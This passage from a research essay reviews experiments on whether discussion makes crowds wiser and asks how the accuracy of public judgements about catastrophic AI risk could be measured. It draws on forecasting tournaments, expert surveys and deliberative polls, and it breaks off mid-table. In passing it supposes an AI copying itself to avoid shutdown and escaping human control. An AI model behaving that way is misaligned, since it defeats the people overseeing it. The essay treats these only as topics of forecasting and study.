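The groups seem to have done more than combine their first guesses. Navajas and colleagues compared the groups' answers with those given by seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the groups were more accurate than all seven. They then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students and asked them how they had reached agreement. The students gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average rating of 7.7 out of 10, well above any other explanation. The average answer of four of these laboratory groups was also more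 accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers from the event.

In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford finds the result compelling but notes that a minute is not long for five people to discuss anything, and would like another research team to replicate it. The study had enough participants to measure the effect precisely on its four questions, but with so few questions, the researchers could learn little about how much the effect varies from one topic to another.

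### Larger groups and different kinds of problem

*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) tested whether discussion also helps when it can spread through a whole room. The participants were 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French cities, divided into 33 groups of 22 to 212 people. Each group sat in a grid and received one problem. People worked on it in silence for about five minutes, then discussed it for ten minutes with their immediate neighbours, at most eight people. They wrote down an answer every minute. Because everyone had a slightly different set of neighbours, a good argument could spread across the room.

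Discussion was most effective on problems with a provable answer. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Many people think they need to know whether Linda is married. The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84% after discussion. On a trick question about the price of a sweet and a baguette, it rose from 41% to 91%. The number of groups with a majority for the correct answer rose from two to all 13 of those working on these problems.

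The results for factual questions were mixed. Most people greatly underestimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building (73), and discussion raised the average towards the correct figure in all six groups. Four other groups estimated the number of goals scored in the 2010 football World Cup (145), and discussion made two of their averages more accurate and two less accurate. Individuals' mean error on this question still fell from 96 goals to 52, because people with extreme guesses moved towards the middle. In the formula, discussion reduced b on the lifts question but only σ on the goals question. Discussion would therefore have made the average estimate of a thousand people more accurate for the lifts but not for the goals.

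Mercier and Claidière don't think people were merely conforming, because in nine of the ten groups with a factual question, people moved further towards the correct answer than towards the group's pre-discussion average. They conclude that discussion never consistently harmed the crowd's answer. This is true of their data, but they tested only two factual questions, with ten groups in total. They also asked about two value choices, including how much compensation someone should receive for losing a little finger at work, but draw no strong conclusions from them.

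The experiment had no group that stayed silent throughout, so it compared each group's discussion with its own silent phase. An earlier experiment by the same researchers did have one, but it used only logical and mathematical problems and groups of 11 to 25. Some participants talked to their neighbours, while others could only see their neighbours' answers. Those who talked improved faster, and the number of talking groups with a correct majority rose from three of 12 to all 12.

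### Breaking a problem into parts

A group can reason its way to a good estimate by splitting the question into parts that its members know something about, even though they can't prove the answer by argument as they could with a logical problem. One group in Argentina had to estimate the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. They guessed that the monument was about 70 metres tall, compared it to a 20-floor building, argued over whether each floor would have 10 or 15 steps, and settled on 250. The correct answer is 206.

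This example comes from *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026), since published in *Nature Communications*. The researchers call the approach Collective Fermi Estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for quick calculations of this kind. Two of them had also worked on the Buenos Aires event. This time, the team recorded what people said by having them talk in text chatrooms of four.

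In the first of three experiments, 500 people in 125 groups had up to five minutes to discuss each question. The groups' agreed answers had 39% less error than the averages of their members' first guesses. Ten trained raters then read the conversations and scored how far each group had broken the problem into parts and how far it had just shared and combined its members' first guesses. Groups that did more to break the problem into parts had smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). These groups had not started with better guesses, and groups that talked for longer were no more accurate.

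A correlation could still arise because some groups were better at both reasoning and estimating. To address this, the second experiment randomly assigned 60 new groups to one of two instructions. Half watched a video telling them to divide the problem into smaller estimates and calculate the answer from those, and half watched one telling them to share their initial estimates and combine them however they liked. The groups that broke the problem down made smaller errors, so the method itself helped. The effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The agreed answers of these groups were more accurate than 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% under the other instruction.

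The third experiment tested whether the method needs a group. All 160 participants were told to break problems down, but half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Both improved, but those in groups improved more (0.69 standard deviations against 0.28). The difference can't be explained by the opportunity to think the question over, a doubt raised by the TEDx experiment, because people working alone had the same opportunity. Groups were also more likely to use phrases such as "too much" or "too little", which suggests that members were correcting one another's assumptions.

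The improvement in the third experiment was in individual answers, though, and the World Cup question shows that individual error can fall while the crowd's average stays just as wrong. The second experiment compared the errors of separate groups of four, so it doesn't show how much better the average of hundreds of such groups would be. The second experiment does suggest a simple change to mass deliberation on factual questions, asking groups to work out an estimate step by step before anyone mentions a figure.

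### Herding

The main argument against discussion is that it can cause herding, in which people follow one another's choices instead of their own knowledge. In *The network science of collective intelligence*, Centola (2022) associates herding with situations where people choose in sequence and earlier choices influence later ones, which can produce market bubbles and crashes. The same can happen with music charts. In one experiment, almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners saw how often others had downloaded it.

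Herding reduces accuracy most when it affects the whole crowd. For example, if people in every group can see the same running total, their errors will be correlated across groups as well as within them. In the tower example, where discussion has cut both bias and spread, a correlation of just 0.05 between the errors of people in different groups would raise the typical error of the crowd of 1,000 from 15.2 to 17.6 metres. Adding more people could not bring it below 17.5 metres.

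In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a mild form of influence on 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and received money for accurate answers. They answered each question five times without talking to each other. Between attempts, some saw the average of the group's answers, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither.

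Students' answers converged when they saw other people's, but the accuracy of their collective estimate changed little. Its error fell slightly, although the paper's title implies that it rose. The range of answers narrowed so that the truth lay towards its edge or outside it, rather than in the middle, and the students became more confident. Anyone consulting such a group might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the truth lay among its similar, confident answers.

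Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the students' individual answers had improved. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut (2011) and his co-authors explained why this is compatible with a collective failure. For any set of answers,

average squared individual error = squared error of the average + variance of the answers

If the variance of the estimates falls while their average stays the same, the typical individual error must fall too. For example, if a crowd's average stays 30 metres too high while its spread falls from 60 to 40 metres, the typical individual error falls from 67 to 50 metres. Both sides were therefore right, because influence made the students' individual estimates more accurate but did little to improve their combined answer.

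### When influence helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, challenged the conclusion that influence does not make the average estimate more accurate. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group with no contact. In the decentralised network, each person saw the answers of the same number of others. In the centralised one, everyone saw the answer of one central person. People estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, then revised their estimates twice.

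In the decentralised networks, the average reliably became more accurate even as the answers converged, because people with accurate answers tended to revise them less and everyone else moved towards them. In the centralised networks, the outcome depended on whether the central person's answer pulled the group towards the truth. In a later review, Centola therefore recommends less centralised communication as the most reliable way to improve a crowd.

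*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 people and argues that unequal influence doesn't make crowds less accurate on every question. On many questions, most people guess low and a few guess far too high, so a few large errors dominate the average. An influential person chosen at random is unlikely to be one of those few, and will probably pull the average back to a more sensible level. Unequal influence can therefore help on such questions, but it tends to do harm when the first guesses are more evenly distributed.

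An open conversation gives some people more influence than others, even if nobody is formally in charge. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) start from this point in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*. They recruited 4,000 people online, put them in groups of 20 and gave each group one of ten questions. Half the groups chatted by text for three minutes, while the other half only exchanged numbers over several rounds.

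Chatting made the group's average more accurate in 54% of cases, and exchanging numbers did so in 45%. Neither figure is distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance, so the reliable gain from exchanging numbers in the 2017 experiment did not reappear. But whether chatting helped depended strongly on where people's first guesses lay.

Suppose five people guess 100, 150, 200, 250 and 1,300, for an average of 400. If the truth is 220, four of the five are on the same side of the average as the truth, and whoever dominates the discussion will probably pull the average down towards it. If the truth is 600, only one of them is on the same side as the truth, and discussion will probably make the average worse. In the experiment, discussion improved the average in 69% of groups where most people were on the same side as the truth, but in only 40% where most were on the other side. Groups also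 did better when their most talkative member had started on the same side as the truth, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

This is a concern for mass deliberation because the pattern of first guesses depends largely on the question. A question that misleads most people overall will probably mislead most people in most groups. The groups would then tend to move in the same wrong direction, and averaging thousands of them would preserve the error. Equal speaking time, which Stanford's software tries to enforce, might limit the influence of talkative people, but none of these experiments tested that.

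It is not clear why discussion did so much more for the audience in Buenos Aires. The groups there met face to face and had to agree on an answer. People may also find it easier to reason together in a group of five than in a chatroom where 20 strangers type at once. The choice of questions may matter too. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát deliberately chose questions so that the majority was on the wrong side about as often as the right one. In the older experiments that they reanalysed, the majority was on the right side in 63% of trials and the wrong side in 29%, which would have made influence look more helpful than it is on a wider range of questions.

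### From quiz questions to AI risk

Discussion reduced shared bias in these experiments when some people knew something useful and others could recognise that it was right. Anyone can follow the proof about Linda, and most people know roughly how many steps there are between floors. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions on which people can easily judge whether an answer is correct. People considering whether AI will cause a catastrophe have fewer agreed facts. They can break the question into parts, such as how capable AI systems will become and whether people will be able to control them, but experts disagree about the parts too. If most participants share a mistaken assumption about one part, every group could build that assumption into its estimate, even if the rest of its reasoning is careful.

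Feedback on catastrophic AI risk is also much slower. The researchers could look up the number of lifts and see at once that discussion had reduced the bias. Organisers of a deliberation on catastrophic risk would see people's answers converge, but could not tell whether the average had moved closer to the truth. Forecasts about AI that can be checked within a year or two only partly solve this problem. Participants lack feedback too. In the 2017 network experiment, the crowd improved because accurate people were less willing to change their answers, which suggests that they had some sense of how much they knew. People usually acquire that sense by learning whether their earlier judgements were right, which nobody has been able to do for an AI catastrophe.

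A forecast of danger can also change the outcome. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of climate change, where pessimistic predictions may lead governments to act. Similarly, an accurate public warning about AI could look like a false alarm if it prompted precautions that prevented the harm.

Finally, people lose nothing by changing their minds about the Empire State Building. Several of the experiments paid them for accuracy, and nobody had a reason to mislead the group. A person's views about AI risk may be tied to their job, politics or trust in technology companies, and a participant who hopes to influence policy may argue for a figure without believing it. Centola notes that critics of public deliberation expect it to polarise people and make their collective judgement worse. Experiments on lifts and football goals cannot settle whether the critics are right, because few people care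 enough about the answers to take sides.

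## Can accuracy be measured when the question is AI risk?

No study has yet measured whether mass deliberation makes people's judgements of AI risk more accurate. Nobody can yet check whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so researchers need a substitute measure, such as a knowledge quiz, a score on short-term forecasts or a comparison with experts. People can improve on any of these without judging the risk of extinction more accurately.

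### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident and wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

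Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe. If an event has a true probability of p and someone forecasts f, the score is (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when f equals p.

This reasoning fails for extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.000001. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The lower forecast therefore gets the better score whenever anyone can check, even if the true risk was 20%, and a forecast of zero does best. The result would also come too late to inform decisions about the risk, and survival would be little evidence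 against the 20% forecast, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

Weather forecasters get around the last problem by predicting rain thousands of times, but there is no such series for human extinction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that none of the past events people have used for comparison is informative about losing control of a superintelligent AI. These events include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also consider forecasting tournaments a poor fit for the subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find, but they try to improve the forecasts rather than abandon them. There is a case for that, since any decision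 about how much to spend on precautions implies a rough estimate of the risk.

Forecasts about milder AI risks are easier to score. For example, the FBI publishes the cybercrime losses that Americans report each year, so researchers can check a forecast of a year's losses within months of that year's end.

### What short-term questions can show

Researchers can also score short-term questions about AI and hope that people who do well on them are better judges of the long term. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast four developments over the coming year:

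| Question | Ana | Ben | Outcome | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI pass a difficult mathematics test? | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Will AI complete a week-long software project? | 60% | 50% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Will an AI-enabled cyberattack do $10 billion of damage? | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Will an AI error shut down a national power grid? | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
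| Average | | | | 0.095 | 0.158 |

Ana has the better average. She was right to expect faster technical progress, although Ben did better on the two questions about harm. With only four questions, either result could easily be luck.

Suppose Ana puts the chance of extinction from AI at 18% and Ben puts it at 0.06%. Each of them multiplied two estimates: the chance that AI will surpass people at most kinds of work by 2100, and the chance that such an AI would cause extinction. Ana's estimates are 90% and 20%, while Ben's are 60% and 0.1%. After a year in which AI advances faster than he expected, Ben raises his 60% to 90%. His estimate of extinction rises from 0.06% to 0.09%, but Ana's is still 200 times higher. The mathematics and software questions tested the first estimate, but nearly all of their disagreement is about the second.

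Some surveys include questions that bear more directly on the second judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews one in which about half the questions were about performance on AI research benchmarks and the rest were about real-world effects, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and people losing control of AI systems. But a forecaster who correctly predicts small failures may be wrong about whether people could contain a large one.

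### Four months of argument

The best evidence on how much argument changes estimates of catastrophic AI risk comes from two Forecasting Research Institute projects. Both involved experts and superforecasters, not the general public, so they provide a small-group baseline.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams to compare their reasons. Each team wrote up the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower figures. The organisers offered incentives for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

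According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert estimated a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster estimated 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median estimates were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when no one is likely to prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. The difference between near and distant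 forecasts may have another explanation, because people can agree about the next few years and still disagree about what more powerful AI would do later. Ana and Ben, for example, still disagreed widely about extinction after Ben had accepted her view of AI progress.

### Eight weeks between sceptics and worriers

Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had barely met the arguments about AI extinction before, and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. The institute's second project, the 2023 exchange between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk, therefore dealt only with AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned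 participant 31, compared with an average of two hours of small-group discussion at the Meta forum.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population below 1 million or annual world output below $1 trillion.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
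|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates. Six of them did, but three of those six credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI's release of GPT-4. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the gap would have narrowed without any discussion. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the disagreement, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the researchers asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years.

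Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. They also agreed about much of the future. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

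Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement. Participants had spent weeks looking for short-term questions that would reduce their disagreement, so scores on whatever AI questions happen to resolve in the next few years are likely to be even weaker evidence of who is right.

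For some purposes, the exact probability may not matter. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. On that view, a deliberation could give useful advice without finding the right number, as long as people agreed that the risk was too high to ignore.

Most people have less settled views on AI risk than these participants did, so unselected members of the public might shift their views much further, though not necessarily towards the truth.

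### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems scored at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, for Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. Across four AI questions, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and superforecasters 9.7%.

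Yet experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. For instance, the experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on the climate ones. A score based only on AI questions may therefore reflect general optimism about technological progress as much as good judgement about AI.

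Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. On questions about catastrophe, the same rule would score well in every year before a catastrophe occurred.

The institute then compared accuracy on the resolved questions with views about risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, short-term accuracy offers little help in choosing between high and low estimates of extinction risk.

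Some results are more encouraging for mass deliberation. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, at about the 3rd percentile, so the public has plenty of room to improve. The median of participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

Nobody has tested whether deliberation would bring the public closer to the skilled forecasters on AI questions, but the experiment would be feasible. Organisers could randomly assign a few thousand people to deliberate or to join a control group, ask both groups to forecast AI developments over the next year, and compare their Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Suitable methods already exist. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) uses software to generate and regularly update 1,000 forecasting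 questions for testing AI systems, though the questions are not about AI risk. This experiment could show whether deliberation improves short-term forecasts, but not whether it improves estimates of extinction risk.

### Agreement with experts

Another possible measure is whether deliberation moves the public towards expert opinion. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys that put the same questions to AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, so their answers can be compared. The public panel consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so it is probably better informed than average.

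In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The public also expects slower progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

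However, only 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. A deliberation that moved people towards the experts on every question would make them both more worried about a major accident and more hopeful about AI as a whole.

Superforecasters and experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so there is no single expert view for the public to move towards. In a survey alongside the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. If deliberation raised the graduates' median to 3%, it would match the experts' but be further from the superforecasters'. The tournament gave no reason, based on the two groups' track records, to prefer one over the other. Experts can also share a bias,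 for example if people who worry about AI are more likely to work on its risks or to answer surveys about them.

Expert estimates also depend on the assumptions behind the question. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, but 10% if it progressed rapidly. A small change in the public's estimate might mean that people had started to assume a different speed of AI progress.

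Even the meaning of an expert's answer can be unclear. Researchers sometimes make a question about the distant future easier to score by asking panellists to predict what the panel will later say. An early LEAP report presented answers to one such question as if they were direct probabilities of different levels of AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why such answers can differ from probabilities. Someone who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress may still expect almost no panellists to later report it, because it probably won't happen. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

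LEAP also shows how much opinions change without an organised deliberation. In 2025 and again nine months later, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale for ranking technologies. The average rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. The public average hardly moved over nine months of AI news, so a large shift during a weekend deliberation would probably be an effect of the event.

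### Quizzes, calibration and consistency

A knowledge quiz, like the one about chatbots at the Meta forum, can test whether people understood the briefing. This matters because someone who doesn't know how AI systems are trained may struggle to judge arguments about controlling them. But knowing the basics doesn't settle how large the risk is. The sceptics and the concerned participants would presumably all have passed such a quiz, yet after eight weeks the two groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

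Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that, for example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance occur. If three in ten questions usually turn out "yes", a person who answers 30% to all of them will be well calibrated but unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. Suppose a person gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none occurs. This would happen 37% of the time if the person were exactly right, and 90% of the time if the true risk of each were only 0.1%, so it would still be difficult to tell whether the forecasts were ten times too high.

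Researchers can check whether estimates are consistent before any outcome is known. The chance of extinction from AI can't exceed the chance of extinction from all causes, and an overall estimate must equal the average of the estimates for each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. In an illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned person sees a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery and puts the chance of catastrophe at 6.2% with the discovery and 29.7% without it. The person's overall estimate must then be 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%. A sceptic sees a 20% chance of an alarming discovery and puts the chance of catastrophe at 3.37% with it and 0.41% without it, which makes 1% overall.

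Deliberation might well help people notice when their own answers contradict each other, and correcting a contradiction removes at least one mistake. But the sceptic and the concerned person in this example are both consistent, even though one's estimate is 25 times the other's.

### Percentages, odds and lightning strikes

To measure whether deliberation improves an estimate, researchers need one that stays reasonably stable when they ask for it in different ways. It is far from certain that the public's estimates do. The tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, they asked respondents from the same sample to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance" and gave them ten examples of known probabilities, such as getting tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming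 US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

Both pairs of answers pass the consistency check, since each median for AI is lower than the corresponding median for all causes. Neither format clearly shows what people "really" believe. Percentages usually describe fairly ordinary chances, such as rain or an election result, so a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may say 1% because it sounds tiny. The examples about lightning and presidents may lead people to think the researchers expect an answer in the millions. The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which had more effect. A clearer test would randomly assign people to percentages or odds, each with and without the examples. The survey also didn't test experts or superforecasters,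 whose answers might depend somewhat on the format too.

Even surveys that all use percentages don't agree closely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans gave a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. In an AI Impacts survey, people who had read arguments about AI risk gave a median of 11% for "doom". The surveys' samples and wording differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to choose a baseline for measuring whether deliberation improves accuracy.

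This instability is a serious problem for surveys taken before and after a deliberation. If the briefing compares extinction with lightning, or a speaker mentions a 20% chance, participants may adopt a new scale for their answers without having learned anything about AI. Using the same format in both surveys doesn't prevent this, because participants hear the examples between the two. A control group doesn't fully solve the problem either, because its members don't hear the briefing and may see other numbers in the news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a post by a researcher resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, drew more than 110 million views in September 2026. Millions of people learned that AI researchers were putting the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher.

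The size of a change also depends on the scale used to measure it. Someone who moves from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 has raised their estimate 10,000-fold but adds only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who moves from 40% to 50% adds 10 points, though their estimate has risen by only a quarter. An average in percentage points mostly reflects changes of the second kind. The 6-point rise at the Harvard event is therefore better evidence that worry increased than of how much it increased.

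Organisers could guard against these problems by asking half of the participants and half of the controls for percentages and the rest for odds. If estimates rose relative to the controls in both formats, organisers could be fairly confident about the direction of the change. They could also ask whether AI is more or less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, which doesn't require a number.

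### Where discussion could help

An estimate of AI risk rests on many smaller claims, some of which are easier to improve than the estimate itself. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which claims divide people. They used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many with AI researchers and technology executives.

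The models broke each speaker's argument into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists on the same subject, including people who had never met. For extinction and similar risks, this produced 7,526 pairs of arguments with contradictory conclusions. The models then searched each pair for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other disagreements. The table shows the average share of each type of root disagreement, with examples from the podcast.

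| Type of disagreement | Example | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Could a network of good AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable? | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Factual | Do past countermeasures to new technology tell us about risks with no second chance? | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Value | Does a change that is good on average still call for urgent action? | 11.1% | 6.7% |

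The small remainder concerned definitions, so values played a minor part in both debates. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will develop dangerous abilities and whether people could recover from a failure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared. In a third debate, about AI companions, values and definitions mattered more, because people disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship.

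This suggests using briefings and small groups for different purposes. A briefing can correct factual errors, which may be more common among the public than among podcast guests who follow AI closely. Small groups may be more useful for examining causal claims, about a third of which the speakers left unstated. If someone says AI is dangerous because it will escape human control, another member can ask how it would escape and why nobody could stop it. Such questions can show people that their conclusion depends on a step they had not examined. This approach is also consistent with the experiments in which groups made better estimates by splitting a problem into parts.

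Forecasts are harder to improve through discussion alone. A group can make sure everyone is using the same timescale, or work out what they would expect to see by 2030 if the optimists were right. But a weekend of discussion won't produce the missing evidence about how fast AI will improve. Koçak and colleagues expect research and critical tests to narrow causal disagreements, and new evidence to narrow disagreements about forecasts.

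Their results come from what people said publicly on one podcast, and language models did most of the classification. Two human reviewers checked whether 200 of the arguments had been extracted accurately and had no reservations about 196, but speakers may have had reasons they didn't mention. The study of sceptics and concerned participants still supports the main result, because the two groups also disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, even after weeks in which differences in values could have emerged.

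Those participants understood where they disagreed but still barely converged. Koçak and colleagues accept that identifying the crucial premises may help observers more than the people arguing. Most members of an unselected public are observers in this sense. They have no published position to defend, so they may be more willing than the experts to revise a premise when someone shows them a problem with it.

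## How far opinions about AI move, and what moves them

Surveys before and after an event can show how far opinions move, even where nobody can check their accuracy. Most deliberative polls on AI have asked about everyday uses, and participants have tended to finish more favourable to it. At the Harvard book event on extinction, the audience finished more worried. These results are compatible, because a person can welcome AI in a benefits office and still fear what a far more capable system might do.

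### A large shift in Norway

In June and September 2022, researchers in Norway held two deliberative polls on AI in public services. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) compares the views of 118 participants and 89 controls on three possible uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, whom to release on parole, and which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work. Both groups rated each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

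| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |

The study's regression models put the three effects between 0.85 and 1.00 points, or about 1.4 to 1.7 points on a 0–10 scale, and all were statistically significant. At the 2023 Meta forum, the effect for the proposal about past conversations was at most 1.15. The Norwegian participants' view on parole moved from slight opposition to slight support. They also rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale, while the controls' ratings stayed the same, but these self-ratings don't measure what participants actually knew.

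The researchers invited 24,001 randomly selected people, and fewer than 1% took part. According to official registers, which cover everyone invited, 61% of participants had higher education and 81% had voted in the 2021 national election, compared with 36% and 69% of the rest. Weighting the results by age, gender and county hardly changed them. But the weights left out education, where the gap was widest, so the shift may be larger than a representative sample of Norwegians would have shown.

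### The later polls

Four of the main polls on AI since 2022 differ considerably in size and in how much detail their organisers' summaries give on changes in opinion.

| Poll | Participants | Controls | Subject | Change in the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | 118 | 89 | AI in public services | Support up on all three uses |
| Meta forum, October 2024 | 887 in five countries | 1,033 | AI agents | Mostly towards a more positive view of AI |
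| US deliberation, October 2025 | 202 national, 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 | Regulation of decision-making algorithms | None given |
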